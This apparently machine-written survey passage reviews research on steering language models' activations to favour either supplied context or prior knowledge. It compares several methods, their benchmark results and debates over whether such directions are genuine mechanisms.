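Gemma's direction works better in the original instruct model (60%) than in the fine-tuned model (48%), even though the researchers trained it in the fine-tuned model. One possible reason is that the fine-tuning prompts always had an instruction in this position, so a prompt without one is unusual for the fine-tuned model but not for the original.

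### When the answer isn't there to copy

Minder and colleagues trained Llama's direction only on single-step false paragraphs, then tested it on their other two datasets. Each pair of numbers in this table shows the score with a written instruction, followed by the score with steering.

| Llama version | Single-step paragraphs (%) | Two-step paragraphs (%) | Arithmetic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct, fine-tuned | 95 / 83 | 92 / 77 | 53 / 37 |
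| Base, ten demonstrations | 25 / 88 | 26 / 81 | 12 / 35 |
| Instruct, no preparation | 45 / 73 | 35 / 69 | 31 / 41 |

Moving to two-step questions lowers the steered scores by only four to seven points, while moving to arithmetic roughly halves them. Steering still beats the written instruction in two of the three versions, partly because the written instruction does so badly there. In Mistral, steering scored zero on arithmetic in all three versions.

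The context answer to a two-step question is still a word in the prompt, while the model usually has to calculate a sum.

Some of the arithmetic contexts contain the whole answer, as in "(5 + 1) / 2 = 7". Others change only one step, as in "5 + 1 = 8", so the model has to work out that the answer is 4. Minder and colleagues report that models are generally better at the first kind, with fine-tuning as well as with steering, and say more work is needed to find out how far models can use the context inside a chain of reasoning.

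This leaves some doubt about whether the coordinate represents "treat the context as true" or something closer to "copy the answer from the context". Both would give the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but different answers to the sums. The lower scores on the sums somewhat favour the second reading, but they don't establish it, because models of this size also make more mistakes at arithmetic, and one mistake under either setting fails the pair. A useful check would be to tell the model to calculate with "5 + 1 = 8", confirm that it can reach 4, and then see whether it also reaches 4 with the +6 setting alone.

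### Do better models separate the two intents more?

The steering results concern what happens after someone edits the coordinate. Minder and colleagues also measured the coordinate in unedited runs, with the intent written in the prompt. For each of the twelve combinations of Llama version and intent format, they calculated the gap

| average of h · u when told to use the context − average of h · u when told to ignore it |.

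Minder and colleagues then found a correlation of 0.908 between the gap and pair accuracy, where 1 would mean that the points lie exactly on a rising line. The correlation was 0.871 for Mistral and 0.975 for Gemma. The gap between the two intents along u is wide in versions that do the task well and very small in versions that do it badly. They take this as evidence that models that perform well have learned to set the value along u.

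That is impressive for a single direction, but the twelve points are not fully independent, because they come from two sets of starting weights and a few kinds of preparation. One point is the model in which the researchers trained u. A large gap is almost guaranteed there, because swapping a coordinate can't change an answer unless the two runs differ in it. Also, a model that hasn't learned what "Context weight: 0" means would fail to separate the intents along any direction that depends on that meaning. Some correlation would therefore appear even if u only reflected the choice without affecting it.

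The correlation also doesn't predict where steering works. In the Llama table, written and steered accuracy correlate at only about 0.34. Doing the task from a written instruction requires the model to turn the words into a choice, while steering requires only that the later layers respond to the coordinate. The unprepared instruct model with the number format responds to steering but rarely follows the written instruction, with 73% accuracy when steered and 6% when instructed in writing. The fine-tuned base models show the opposite pattern.

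### What "fundamental" could mean

In their abstract, Minder and colleagues attribute the choice of source to "a single fundamental subspace". They split this claim into two hypotheses. The first is that the direction is basic to a single model, and that fine-tuning and demonstrations are different ways for the model to learn to set the direction's value. The second is that language models in general have a similar direction.

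There is good evidence for the first hypothesis. The direction works before fine-tuning and in base models that have only seen a few examples, and it carries over to two-step questions. But if every way of learning the task worked by setting the value along this direction, setting that value by hand should control every model that has learned the task. It doesn't work well on the fine-tuned base models or on the Mistral instruct model trained on numbers. Some of these models might respond to larger values than the ones chosen. If they don't, it is more likely that the direction is one way for these networks to represent the choice, available from the start, and that further training can lead them to use another.

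The second hypothesis is weaker than the word "fundamental" suggests. The three model families share a procedure that finds a working direction in each, but they don't share the direction itself. Llama's u can't be used in Gemma, whose activations have 3,584 numbers instead of 4,096. Llama and Mistral have vectors of the same length, but they were developed separately, so the 50th number in one has no particular relation to the 50th in the other. The procedure worked in all three families where it was tried, which is a good record, though all three models have 7 to 9 billion parameters and similar designs, and date from 2023 and 2024.

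The procedure has since worked on newer models and on pictures, though less well. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tested six models that accept images and text, from the Qwen2.5-VL, Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families. They used pictures that contradict common knowledge, such as the Eiffel Tower surrounded by desert, and asked what surrounds the tower. They told the models either to consider only the image or to ignore it. They fine-tuned each model, searched for the layers involved in the choice, trained a direction at those layers and tuned its scale separately for each model. They then applied the direction to the original models, without either instruction.

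Average pair accuracy rose from 14.7% with written instructions to 37.7% with steering. Fine-tuned models with written instructions reached 52.7%. This scoring is more lenient than Minder and colleagues', because a model only has to give the right answer a higher probability than the wrong one, not produce it. So control over images is clearly weaker than control over text, at least with this method.

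Li and colleagues also tried a random direction in the same layers, which scored 5.9%. They describe this as disrupting the model, since the score is below 14.7%. If the random test left out the instruction, as the steering test did, it is better to compare 5.9% with zero, the score of an edit with no effect. Either way, the trained direction does far more than a random one. Because Li and colleagues learned the direction, they claim only that a learned vector can control the choice, not that the original models were already steerable. Minder and colleagues go further and say that the capability was already in the model.

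### More than a choice between two

One coordinate suits a question with two possible answers and an instruction to give one of them. Many questions need both the context and prior knowledge, including the request for criticisms of a newspaper article that Minder and colleagues use to motivate their work. Their suggestions for future work include studying such questions, letting a model determine without being told when to use the context, and testing whether the direction affects other behaviour, such as following instructions in general.

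In *Multi-Step Knowledge Interaction Analysis via Rank-2 Subspace Disentanglement*, Islam, Atanasova and Augenstein (2025) argue that one direction isn't enough for these cases. They distinguish conflicting cases from supportive ones, where the context and prior knowledge give the same answer, and from complementary ones, where the answer needs information from both. They measured activations along a single direction, using the same three model families and four question sets. The coordinates for the different kinds of case overlapped heavily and averaged close to zero.

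If the coordinate records how much the model relies on the context minus how much it relies on prior knowledge, it shows which source the model relies on more, but not how much it relies on each. A model that relies heavily on both might have a value of 3 − 3 = 0, the same as a model that relies on neither (0 − 0 = 0).

Their solution is a pair of directions at right angles, one for the context and one for prior knowledge. With P now keeping the part of the activation that lies in the plane of both, steering becomes

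h̃ = (I − P)h + c · u_c + p · u_p,

where c and p are two separate settings. To favour prior knowledge they use p = 2.5 and c = 1.95, to favour the context p = 2.0 and c = 2.5, and for both together 2.5 each. Across the three models and four datasets, the steered answers agreed with those that a written instruction produced in 83% to 96% of cases.

The second direction clearly helps describe what a model is doing, but it is less clear that control requires it. In a supportive case, both instructions lead to the same answer, so the overlap between supportive and conflicting cases is not a failure of a direction trained to tell those instructions apart. A setting halfway along a single direction might also make a model use both sources. Islam and colleagues compare their steering with written instructions, which doesn't test that possibility.

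They do show that having two settings can be useful for longer answers. A larger model judged that 243 of 450 responses based on supplied documents contained claims the documents didn't support. Regenerating the responses with both coordinates set to values typical of accurate ones reduced that to 193. The settings were 2.1 for prior knowledge and 1.94 for context, close to the inaccurate responses' averages of 2.23 and 1.86, so this is a much smaller change than the ±6 used for Llama.

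Minder and colleagues call their direction a knob, but they tested it with only two values, one for each source. Two values are enough for a question like "What is the capital of France?" because no sensible answer lies between London and Paris. Questions with one-word answers can't show whether an intermediate value would produce a good answer about the newspaper article.

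## Other ways to shift the choice, and where they fail

Minder and colleagues change one number in the middle of the network. Other researchers have adjusted the output probabilities, adjusted small sets of features inside an activation, or shifted activations along directions calculated by averaging instead of training. All of these methods can move some answers between London and Paris, but they need different kinds of access to the model, and several work much less well outside short factual questions.

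### Exaggerating the effect of the context

Anyone who can read a model's output scores can shift its choice without touching its activations. Shi, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Trusting Your Evidence*, do this with context-aware decoding. For each new token, the model runs once with the context and the question, and once with the question alone. The method then exaggerates the difference between the two sets of scores:

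new score = (1 + α) · score with context − α · score without context.

In terms of probabilities, each possible answer a gets the weight

p(a | c, q) · [ p(a | c, q) / p(a | q) ]^α,

and dividing by the total turns the weights into probabilities. Suppose the false sentence raises the probability of London from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers that of Paris from 0.9 to 0.6, so Paris still wins. With α = 1, London's weight is 0.4 × 0.4/0.1 = 1.6 and Paris's is 0.6 × 0.6/0.9 = 0.4. London now wins with a probability of 0.8.

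Shi and colleagues tested this on NQ-Swap, which applies Longpre and colleagues' word swaps to Natural Questions. LLaMA 30B, a model from 2023, gave the context answer 9.6% of the time with ordinary decoding and 37.7% with the new method. On MemoTrap, where the model must end a familiar saying with a different word, such as "Better late than early", the model's score rose from 25.8% to 50.6%. The new method usually helped with unaltered passages too, except with FLAN-T5, whose 11-billion-parameter version fell from 85.5% to 82.5%.

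Setting α to −1 leaves only the scores the model computes without the context, which is the same as deleting the context. If the user can separate the false text from the question, deleting it is simpler than using any method that steers towards prior knowledge. Steering is more useful when the text also contains something the model needs.

Context-aware decoding can only amplify a shift that the context has already caused, so there is little to amplify if the false sentence barely changes the probabilities. Researchers are still working on variants, including Tao and Agrawal's *No-Worse Context-Aware Decoding* (2026) and *Two Views, Two Strengths* (2026).

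### Using two small models to steer a large one

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, take the difference from two other models instead. Their method, CSKS, fine-tunes one small model to follow the context and another to answer from memory. It then adjusts the scores of a model about ten times larger:

new score = large model's score + α · (context-following model's score − memory-following model's score).

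Suppose the large model gives Paris a score of 5 and London 3. The context-following model gives them 1 and 4, and the memory-following model gives them 4 and 1. Subtracting the memory-following scores from the context-following scores gives −3 for Paris and +3 for London. With α = 0.5, half of each difference is added to the large model's scores, which become 3.5 for Paris and 4.5 for London, so London now scores higher. A negative α raises Paris's score and lowers London's.

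Wang and colleagues tested CSKS on questions with two options, the context answer and the prior answer. They rated each question's difficulty from 3 to 7, with more points for an implausible false answer, a longer supporting text and a better-known subject. The sensitivity score is the percentage of all difficulty points that come from questions the model answered from the context.

| Method | Llama 3 70B, MuSiQue | Llama 3 70B, PopQA | Qwen2.5 72B, MuSiQue | Qwen2.5 72B, PopQA |
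|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 38.1 | 34.3 | 42.6 | 43.6 |
| Written instruction | 53.1 | 57.1 | 52.3 | 54.6 |
| Context-aware decoding | 37.0 | 32.7 | 67.7 | 67.8 |
| CSKS | 66.7 | 66.2 | 89.3 | 92.2 |

Context-aware decoding helped Qwen a lot and slightly hurt Llama. Wang and colleagues suggest that large models rely so heavily on prior knowledge that comparing runs with and without the context gives too weak a signal. That could explain the Llama result, but the Qwen model is just as large, so size can't be the whole reason.

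CSKS doesn't need the large model's weights. It worked on GPT-3.5 Turbo through an interface that gave only the five most likely tokens, raising the score on MuSiQue from 51.2 to 93.5. When a question offers two options, both are probably among those five tokens. In an open question, London might not be among them, and CSKS then couldn't select it.

Steering modestly reduced Qwen's general ability. On eight subjects from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 83.1% at α = 2 and to 85.0% at α = −2. A pair of small models with 3 billion parameters steered Qwen about as well as a pair with 7 billion. But as α grows, the difference between the small models' scores outweighs the large model's own scores. A high sensitivity score may then come from the small models rather than the large one.

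### Editing sparse features

An activation mixes many kinds of information, so pushing it in one direction may change several things at once. Zhao, Devoto and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Knowledge Selection Behaviours in LLMs via SAE-Based Representation Engineering*, try to make a more selective edit with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network trained to rewrite an activation h as a sum of feature vectors from a large dictionary:

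h ≈ z₁f₁ + z₂f₂ + … + zₙfₙ + b.

Most of the values z are zero for any one activation, and researchers hope that each feature has a single meaning.

Their method, SpARE, works as follows:

1. collect prompts that contain a conflict, and sort them by whether the unedited model gave the context answer or the prior answer;
2. convert the last token's activations into feature values, and keep the few features whose values best predict which answer the model gave;
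3. assign each feature to the answer for which its average value is higher, and record that average as its typical value;
4. on a new prompt, remove the features for the unwanted source and add those for the wanted one.

The edit has two limits. It removes no more of a feature than is present, and it adds only enough to bring a feature up to its typical value. Suppose the goal is the prior answer. A context feature has a typical value of 3 and a current value of 2, and a memory feature has a typical value of 4 and a current value of 1. SpARE removes 2 of the first and adds 3 of the second:

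h̃ = h + α · (3f_memory − 2f_context).

Adding the changes to h preserves the parts of h that the autoencoder failed to capture. When Zhao and colleagues instead replaced h with a version rebuilt from the edited features, accuracy fell almost to zero.

SpARE beat earlier methods of editing activations by about 10% and contrastive decoding methods by about 15%. In Gemma 2 9B, it used fewer than 0.05% of the features in the six layers it edited. But it needs a trained autoencoder for each of those layers, and many models don't have them.

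Unlike Minder and colleagues' direction, SpARE's features come from choices the model made without an instruction. A drawback is that some of the selected features may reflect how familiar the subject is, because models tend to answer from memory when a fact is well known.

### A direction from two averages

In *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?*, published in October 2026, Lou, Hu and colleagues find a direction without training anything. They compare a clean prompt, which contains only the question, with a conflict prompt, which puts a false passage before it. They calculate the direction only from questions that the model answers correctly on their own and in four paraphrases, but falsely after the passage.

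At each layer they average the last token's activations over the clean prompts and over the conflict prompts. If the averages are a and b, their cosine similarity is

s = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| and |b| are the lengths of the vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For a = (3, 1) and b = (1, 3) it is 6/10 = 0.6. Lou and colleagues choose the layer where s is lowest, but exclude the final layer if its low value merely reflects the answer the model is about to give. They steer there by adding αv to the last token's activation, with v = a − b, so a positive α favours prior knowledge and a negative one favours the context.

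They chose layer 10 in Llama 3.1 8B, layer 16 in Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B, and layer 21 in Qwen3 8B. Minder and colleagues also used layer 16 for Mistral, but later layers for Llama and Gemma. When Lou and colleagues tried steering at every layer, the layers with the lowest similarity generally gave the strongest effects.

They compared their method with several others, including ContextFocus, which Anand and colleagues published in January 2026. ContextFocus steers activations to make a model more faithful to its context, and searches for the best layer to steer. The tests used NQ-Swap and MacNoise, a set of retrieved passages with the answers replaced. The table shows how often Llama gave the wanted answer. A reply counted only if its first 256 tokens contained that answer and not the other one.

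| Method | NQ-Swap, towards prior (%) | NQ-Swap, towards context (%) | MacNoise, towards prior (%) | MacNoise, towards context (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 33.7 | 49.4 | 46.1 | 27.3 |
| ContextFocus | 44.6 | 56.8 | 50.2 | 31.5 |
| Minder and colleagues' direction | 53.5 | 52.3 | 55.2 | 30.1 |
| CSKS | 52.4 | 57.2 | 53.7 | 32.2 |
| PH3 (Jin and colleagues) | 48.3 | 52.4 | 49.5 | 28.9 |
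| JuICE (Li and colleagues) | 53.4 | 54.5 | 53.2 | 34.0 |
| SpARE | 58.7 | 52.7 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| Lou and colleagues' direction | 56.8 | 55.5 | 57.5 | 32.8 |

The averaged direction is a simple method, but it beats Minder and colleagues' trained direction in all four columns here, and also in Gemma, Mistral and Qwen3. The gap is largest in Gemma, where the averaged direction produces 80.9% prior answers on NQ-Swap and the trained direction produces 58.6%. The comparison may favour the averaged direction, because Lou and colleagues calculated it from other NQ-Swap questions, while the trained direction originally came from Fakepedia.

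On Llama, however, at least one of SpARE, CSKS and JuICE scores higher than it in every column. Lou and colleagues mark their own 55.5% as the best NQ-Swap score for steering towards the context, although CSKS reached 57.2% and ContextFocus 56.8%.

They also tested a direction from a random split of the data, which hardly changed the answers. This is a weak control if they subtracted the averages of two random groups. Those averages would be nearly equal, so their difference would be a very short vector, and adding it with the same multiplier α would have almost no effect. A random vector with the same length as v would be a fairer comparison.

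### What happens at intermediate strengths

Lou and colleagues also varied α gradually and found that the average share of prior answers rose smoothly while the share of context answers fell. Four larger models mostly showed the same pattern.

At intermediate strengths, replies sometimes contained both answers, either pointing out the disagreement or just merging the two claims. When a passage dated the first Ninja Turtles comic to 1999, Llama replied that it came out "in 1984, not 1999", which is arguably more useful than either date alone. Other mixed replies were worse. When Mistral was asked about a man's citizenship, its answer changed from "Cambodia" to "Romania and Cambodia" and then to "Romania", the prior answer.

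Some replies never changed. After a passage that placed Antarctica's George V Coast in Africa, one model kept answering "Africa" even at α = 3.

### How much of the direction concerns conflict

Only the conflict prompts have a passage before the question, so v might partly represent the presence of a passage as well as the conflict. To check this, Lou and colleagues calculated two more directions after replacing the false passage, one with a passage that agreed with the right answer and one with an irrelevant passage. The table shows how many percentage points each direction added to the share of prior answers when used to steer towards prior knowledge.

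| Dataset | Unedited share (%) | Gain, direction from conflicting passages | Gain, direction from agreeing passages | Gain, direction from irrelevant passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParaConflict | 15.9 | 70.6 | 56.7 | 58.1 |
| MacNoise | 46.2 | 27.3 | 20.9 | 15.9 |
| MemoTrap | 67.1 | 17.0 | 4.6 | 8.2 |
| CounterFact | 36.0 | 18.4 | 10.1 | 13.1 |

Lou and colleagues conclude that their direction captures more than general context sensitivity. Conflicting passages did give the strongest direction every time. But passages with no conflict gave about 80% as much improvement on ParaConflict, and between about a quarter and three-quarters as much on the other datasets. The three directions are also less than 30 degrees apart, whereas unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are usually close to 90 degrees apart.

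So a large part of v probably represents the presence of a passage. The part specific to conflict matters more when steering towards the context. On CounterFact, the direction from conflicting passages raised context answers from 60.8% to 64.1%, while the directions from agreeing and irrelevant passages reduced them to 57.6% and 55.1% respectively. Subtracting the average for conflicting passages from the average for agreeing ones would isolate the conflict-specific part better, because both prompts would contain a passage. Lou and colleagues list that subtraction among their controls but don't include it in their results table.

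Steering also makes the model lose some correct answers when there is no conflict. On questions without a false passage that Llama had answered correctly every time, steering towards prior knowledge cut accuracy to 98.0% on ParaConflict, 88.8% on CounterFact, 84.2% on MemoTrap and 80.8% on MacNoise. One likely reason is that a prompt without a passage already resembles the clean average, so adding a multiple of v pushes it well beyond that average. Setting the coordinate to a fixed value instead would give such prompts a smaller push.

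Strong steering can also stop the model from giving a valid output. On MacNoise, Llama gave 1,047 valid outputs without steering and 749 at the strength Lou and colleagues selected. The share of prior answers rose from 46.7% to 72.4%. If these are shares of the valid outputs, the number of prior answers rose only from about 489 to 542. By the same calculation, the number on MemoTrap fell from about 418 to 398, even though the share rose from 67.0% to 85.6%.

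### From false facts to documents and conversations

Lou and colleagues then tested the NQ-Swap direction on other datasets without recalculating it. Results for Llama varied widely. Steering it towards prior knowledge raised prior answers from 15.8% to 83.9% on ParaConflict, but only from 35.7% to 38.9% on CounterFact. Steering it towards the context raised context answers from 30.0% to 53.3% on MemoTrap, but only from 60.0% to 60.7% on CounterFact. The same procedure worked much better on CounterFact in Gemma, where prior answers rose from 48.0% to 76.8%.

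They also calculated directions from single kinds of fact, such as religion or sport, and found that these influenced answers about the other kinds. A direction calculated from short false sentences also worked on longer false passages. This is good evidence that the direction doesn't depend on a particular subject or wording.

A harder test is whether it helps with tasks that aren't about false facts. Lou and colleagues chose seven, all of which reward a model for using its prompt:

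- RGB and CRAG supply retrieved documents. RGB's are deliberately false, while CRAG's may be outdated, irrelevant or incomplete.
- LoCoMo, LoCoMo-Plus and LongMemEval ask about details from earlier conversations.
- IFEval and FollowBench give rules for the reply, such as a required format or forbidden words.

The table shows scores before and after steering with the NQ-Swap direction.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B |
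|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | 62.0 → 82.0 | 72.0 → 79.0 | 71.0 → 88.0 | 81.0 → 86.0 |
| CRAG | 23.7 → 25.8 | 27.5 → 30.0 | 26.6 → 27.7 | 27.3 → 28.5 |
| LoCoMo | 8.5 → 13.2 | 9.8 → 13.1 | 8.8 → 10.5 | 9.4 → 10.7 |
| LoCoMo-Plus | 32.7 → 36.7 | 28.2 → 45.4 | 9.2 → 17.2 | 32.7 → 35.9 |
| LongMemEval | 43.2 → 45.4 | 42.8 → 43.8 | 42.0 → 44.2 | 40.2 → 41.6 |
| IFEval | 33.6 → 35.0 | 34.9 → 36.2 | 29.2 → 30.5 | 25.1 → 29.4 |
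| FollowBench | 14.5 → 14.9 | 15.7 → 18.3 | 16.1 → 17.0 | 14.9 → 15.9 |

Every score went up, which is impressive for a direction calculated from swapped names and dates. But most of the large gains are on RGB, another test of false facts. RGB has only 100 questions, and models score higher on it by repeating the passages. In one case counted as a success, the model changed the winner of the 2020 US presidential election from Joe Biden to Donald Trump.

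Most of the improvements elsewhere are between one and five points. Qwen3's 17-point gain on LoCoMo-Plus is the clearest sign that the direction can help a model find and use information when no false fact is involved. The evidence is weaker for the rule-following tasks, where Llama's gain of 0.4 points on FollowBench is smaller than the stated margin of error.

The sign of α is also inconsistent, and the inconsistency is unexplained. In the formula, a positive α pushes the model towards prior knowledge. But in their list of improved replies, Lou and colleagues credit positive values with making models use their prompts more, including in the election example. They may have reversed the sign in these runs. If they didn't, they are wrong to attribute these gains to a greater preference for the context.

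### Copying is easier to trigger than recall

Steering towards the context and towards prior knowledge may not be equally easy. In *To Copy or Not to Copy*, Farahani, Penzkofer and Johansson (2026) compared the two in Gemma 2 2B, T5Gemma 2B and OLMo 2 1B.

They built their direction from pairs of sentences that mention the same wrong answer. For a question about Elkhorn Ridge, which is in Antarctica, the relevant sentence places the ridge in the Americas, while the irrelevant one mentions the Americas only as a source of seeds for gardeners. The direction is the average activation for the irrelevant sentences minus the average for the relevant ones, across 27 kinds of fact. Adding it should make the model treat a false claim as irrelevant, and subtracting it should make the model treat an irrelevant mention as an answer.

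They tried strengths of 1, 3, 30 and 100 in each direction, at three places in the prompt: the subject, the wrong answer and the last token. A strength of −3 was enough to trigger copying at all three places, with little loss of fluency. Restoring recall required +30, worked only at the wrong answer, and sharply raised perplexity, a measure of how improbable the words in a text are. At 100 in either direction the text became incoherent, but answer scores often stayed high, so a test that only checks for the right word can miss serious damage.

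The success rates point the other way. The table gives the best result at any layer, when the question came before the context.

| Model | PopQA, recall restored (%) | PopQA, copying triggered (%) | EntityQuestions, recall restored (%) | EntityQuestions, copying triggered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 66 | 34 | 53 | 38 |
| T5Gemma 2B | 74 | 46 | 74 | 39 |
| OLMo 2 1B | 25 | 15 | 36 | 17 |

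In every case, steering restored recall more often than it triggered copying. When the context came first, steering made Gemma copy only 3% of the time. Steering toward copying is therefore "easier" only in that it needs a smaller α, works in more places and does less harm to the text.

The two tests also used different kinds of context. The context in the recall test made a plain false claim, while the one in the copying test mentioned the wrong answer without connecting it to the question, as in "Official logs include the London entry". A model that then names London as the capital of France is repeating a word from the prompt rather than relying on a false statement, since the prompt doesn't contain one.

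The tenfold difference in strength also calls for some caution. Farahani and colleagues tested nothing between 3 and 30, so the strength needed for recall might be well below 30. Their best results came at different layers, where the vectors may differ in length. Their prompt also told the model to copy the answer from the context if it was there, so restoring recall meant overcoming that instruction, which they acknowledge may have shaped the results.

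Lou and colleagues found no such imbalance in Llama. For ParaConflict and MacNoise, they selected strengths of 1.6 towards prior knowledge and −1.4 towards the context. On NQ-Swap, their steering increased prior answers by 23.1 points and context answers by 6.1.

Changes in attention may explain why it mattered where the vector was added. When Farahani and colleagues added it at the wrong answer, attention to that word dropped in later layers and attention to the subject rose, and the true answer then became more likely. They argue that adding the vector at the last token is too late because the model already relies on the context by then. That can't hold for every model and method, since Minder and colleagues restored prior answers by editing the last token, as did Lou and colleagues.

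### A different kind of prior

Language models learn habits as well as facts. A model asked to count 23 copies of the letter m may answer with a multiple of ten because such numbers are common in text. In *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution*, Zhang, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether Minder and colleagues' method could reduce this kind of error in Llama 3 8B.

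The researchers tested the direction on counting letters and forming acronyms, such as "CAT" from "Counter Affairs Trigram". In both tasks, the model tends to replace the right answer with a more common one. Pushing towards the context did not help, although it should have if the direction controlled how much a model relies on what it learned in training.

| Method | Counting (%) | Acronyms (%) |
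|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 11.5 | 12.8 |
| Steering with Minder and colleagues' method | 9.5 | 3.9 |
| Adding "do not rely on your prior knowledge" | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 72.3 | 99.9 |

Steering made both scores worse, while the written instruction to ignore prior knowledge raised them to nearly half. The model could therefore do many of these tasks when told to, and the instruction must have worked at least partly through something that steering didn't reproduce.

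This null result narrows what the direction could represent. "Prior knowledge" can mean a stored fact, such as Paris, or a general preference for common words and numbers. The direction was trained to switch between a stored fact and a claim in the prompt. Counting letters involves no false claim and no answer to copy, and the model has to work out the result. The null result fits the direction's poor results on Minder and colleagues' sums.

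The test was brief, however. Zhang and colleagues steered at layer 16 with a scaling factor of −1, and report that the other factors they tried only lowered accuracy. Minder and colleagues used +6 to favour the context in Llama, but the signs are comparable only if both teams used the same vector. The null result would be more convincing if Zhang and colleagues had checked that steering still switched the answer between London and Paris in this setup.

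### When a library function no longer exists

Models sometimes need to override what they learned when writing code, because software libraries change after training ends. Bae, Churchwell and colleagues (2025) studied this in *That's Deprecated!*, using Llama 3 models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters. They had each model solve a Python problem, then asked again with a statement that a function from its solution no longer existed. In some prompts they named a replacement that worked identically, and in others they said that an operator had been removed.

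All three models usually kept using what they had learned. The two larger ones followed the new information more often than the smallest. The pattern was the reverse for false capitals, where the smallest model gave the false capital 47.7% of the time after a plain statement and the largest only 0.5%. Following a statement about code takes more skill than repeating a city, because the model has to find another way to solve the problem. When models did follow the new information, their code was correct less often if the prompt offered a replacement than if it only said the function was gone.

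Bae and colleagues then tried steering. They took the difference between the average activations for conflicting and ordinary prompts, and kept only the part along a direction that a classifier had used to tell the two kinds of answer apart. They counted steering as successful when it produced the wanted kind of answer on a prompt where the model hadn't given it without steering. These are the results for the 8-billion-parameter model.

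| Task | Towards prior knowledge (%) | Towards the context (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | 20.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Olympic gold medallists | 3.8 | 24.0 | 11.7 |
| Code, HumanEvalPlus | 26.1 | 10.5 | 13.8 |
| Code, MBPPPlus | 20.0 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Code, with a direction from the question tasks | 25.0 | 9.2 | 12.6 |

For code, steering towards the context succeeded about one time in ten or less, although a programmer with a new library would want the model to follow the context. Steering towards prior knowledge had higher success rates, but these come from relatively few prompts because the models already favoured prior knowledge. The direction from capitals and medallists worked about as well on code as the directions from code, which suggests some overlap between the tasks. Bae and colleagues' abstract describes the 12.6% as an improvement over a random baseline, but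 their results table gives it as the success rate itself.

Steering may still work for code despite these low rates. Bae and colleagues added or subtracted their vector once, whereas most of the other studies searched for the best strength. Their formula also gives a vector that points from ordinary prompts towards conflicting ones, yet they added it to favour prior knowledge and subtracted it to favour the context. Lou and colleagues define their direction the opposite way. Unless this is just a slip in the notation, Bae and colleagues may often have pushed the models away from the answers they wanted.

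## Whether the unedited model uses the direction

Steering can change a model's answer from Paris to London through a mechanism that never operates without steering, so the results so far do not establish whether unedited models use these directions.

Steering is different from both decoding and natural use. Decoding means predicting something, such as the intent, from the coordinate in unedited runs. Natural use means that the coordinate's ordinary variation between prompts helps produce the difference in the model's answers. A direction can allow perfect decoding and strong steering without any natural use.

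### A misleading direction in a tiny network

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, show how this can happen with a network that has three hidden units. It takes a number x and computes

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃ = x.

The network just copies its input, and only the third unit carries the signal to the output. The first unit varies with the input but has no effect on the output, and the second could affect the output but is always zero.

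Now take the direction halfway between the first two units, u = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), and swap the coordinate from a run with x = 5 into a run with x = 1. The activations are (5, 0, 5) and (1, 0, 1), so the coordinates are 5/√2 and 1/√2. The patch adds the difference times u, which is (2, 2, 0):

(1, 0, 1) + (2, 2, 0) = (3, 2, 1),  y = 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The output is 5, as it would be if the input had changed, even though u leaves out the only unit that affects the output in normal runs. The patch took the difference from the first unit, which Makelov and colleagues call causally disconnected, and changed the output through the second, which they call dormant.

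This can happen even when the coordinate has a natural value. The network produces the coordinate 5/√2 by itself, but never the activation (3, 2, 1), because the second unit is always zero.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. Earlier research had found that attention heads pass along which name came first, and that the MLP block in layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues trained one direction inside that MLP block and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They swapped the coordinates along each direction between sentences with the names in opposite orders, which should make the model answer John.

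| What they swapped | Reduction in the preference for the right name (%) | Answers flipped (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MLP, trained direction | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| MLP, same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| MLP, whole activation | −8 | 0.0 |
| Residual stream, trained direction | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Residual stream, same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Residual stream, whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 |

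A 100% reduction would leave the model with no preference between the names on average. The direction in the MLP removed almost half of the preference, even though swapping the whole MLP activation didn't reduce it at all. Most of the direction's effect came from its disconnected part. Makelov and colleagues found a more effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers, so the effect can't depend on anything the block had learned.

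The direction in the residual stream held up much better. Everything computed earlier at a token position has to pass through the residual stream, so no earlier component can bypass the patch at that position. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend looking for directions there. They also recommend checking more than the model's final answers, as they did by tracing which heads write to their residual-stream direction.

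### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue that these cases are facts about how networks represent information, not illusions. They point out that removing the disconnected part can make a good direction look bad too. In the tiny network, the third unit, (0, 0, 1), is obviously the right direction, and the part of it that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping along that part alone raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, instead of to 5.

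This calculation uses the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), which has a length of about 0.45, while a swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one. When both are scaled to length one, this vector and the misleading direction each give an output of 5, so the test can't tell them apart in this network. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge the related problem that rotating the hidden units makes the misleading direction take the role of the right one. Their argument therefore depends on real networks having separate components, such as heads and MLP blocks, that researchers have reason not to mix together.

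Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The model gets 91.6% of these sentences right, so they think a search has failed if the direction it finds flips only about 4% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often share a signal, and that when they do, a component that removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely flips an answer by itself.

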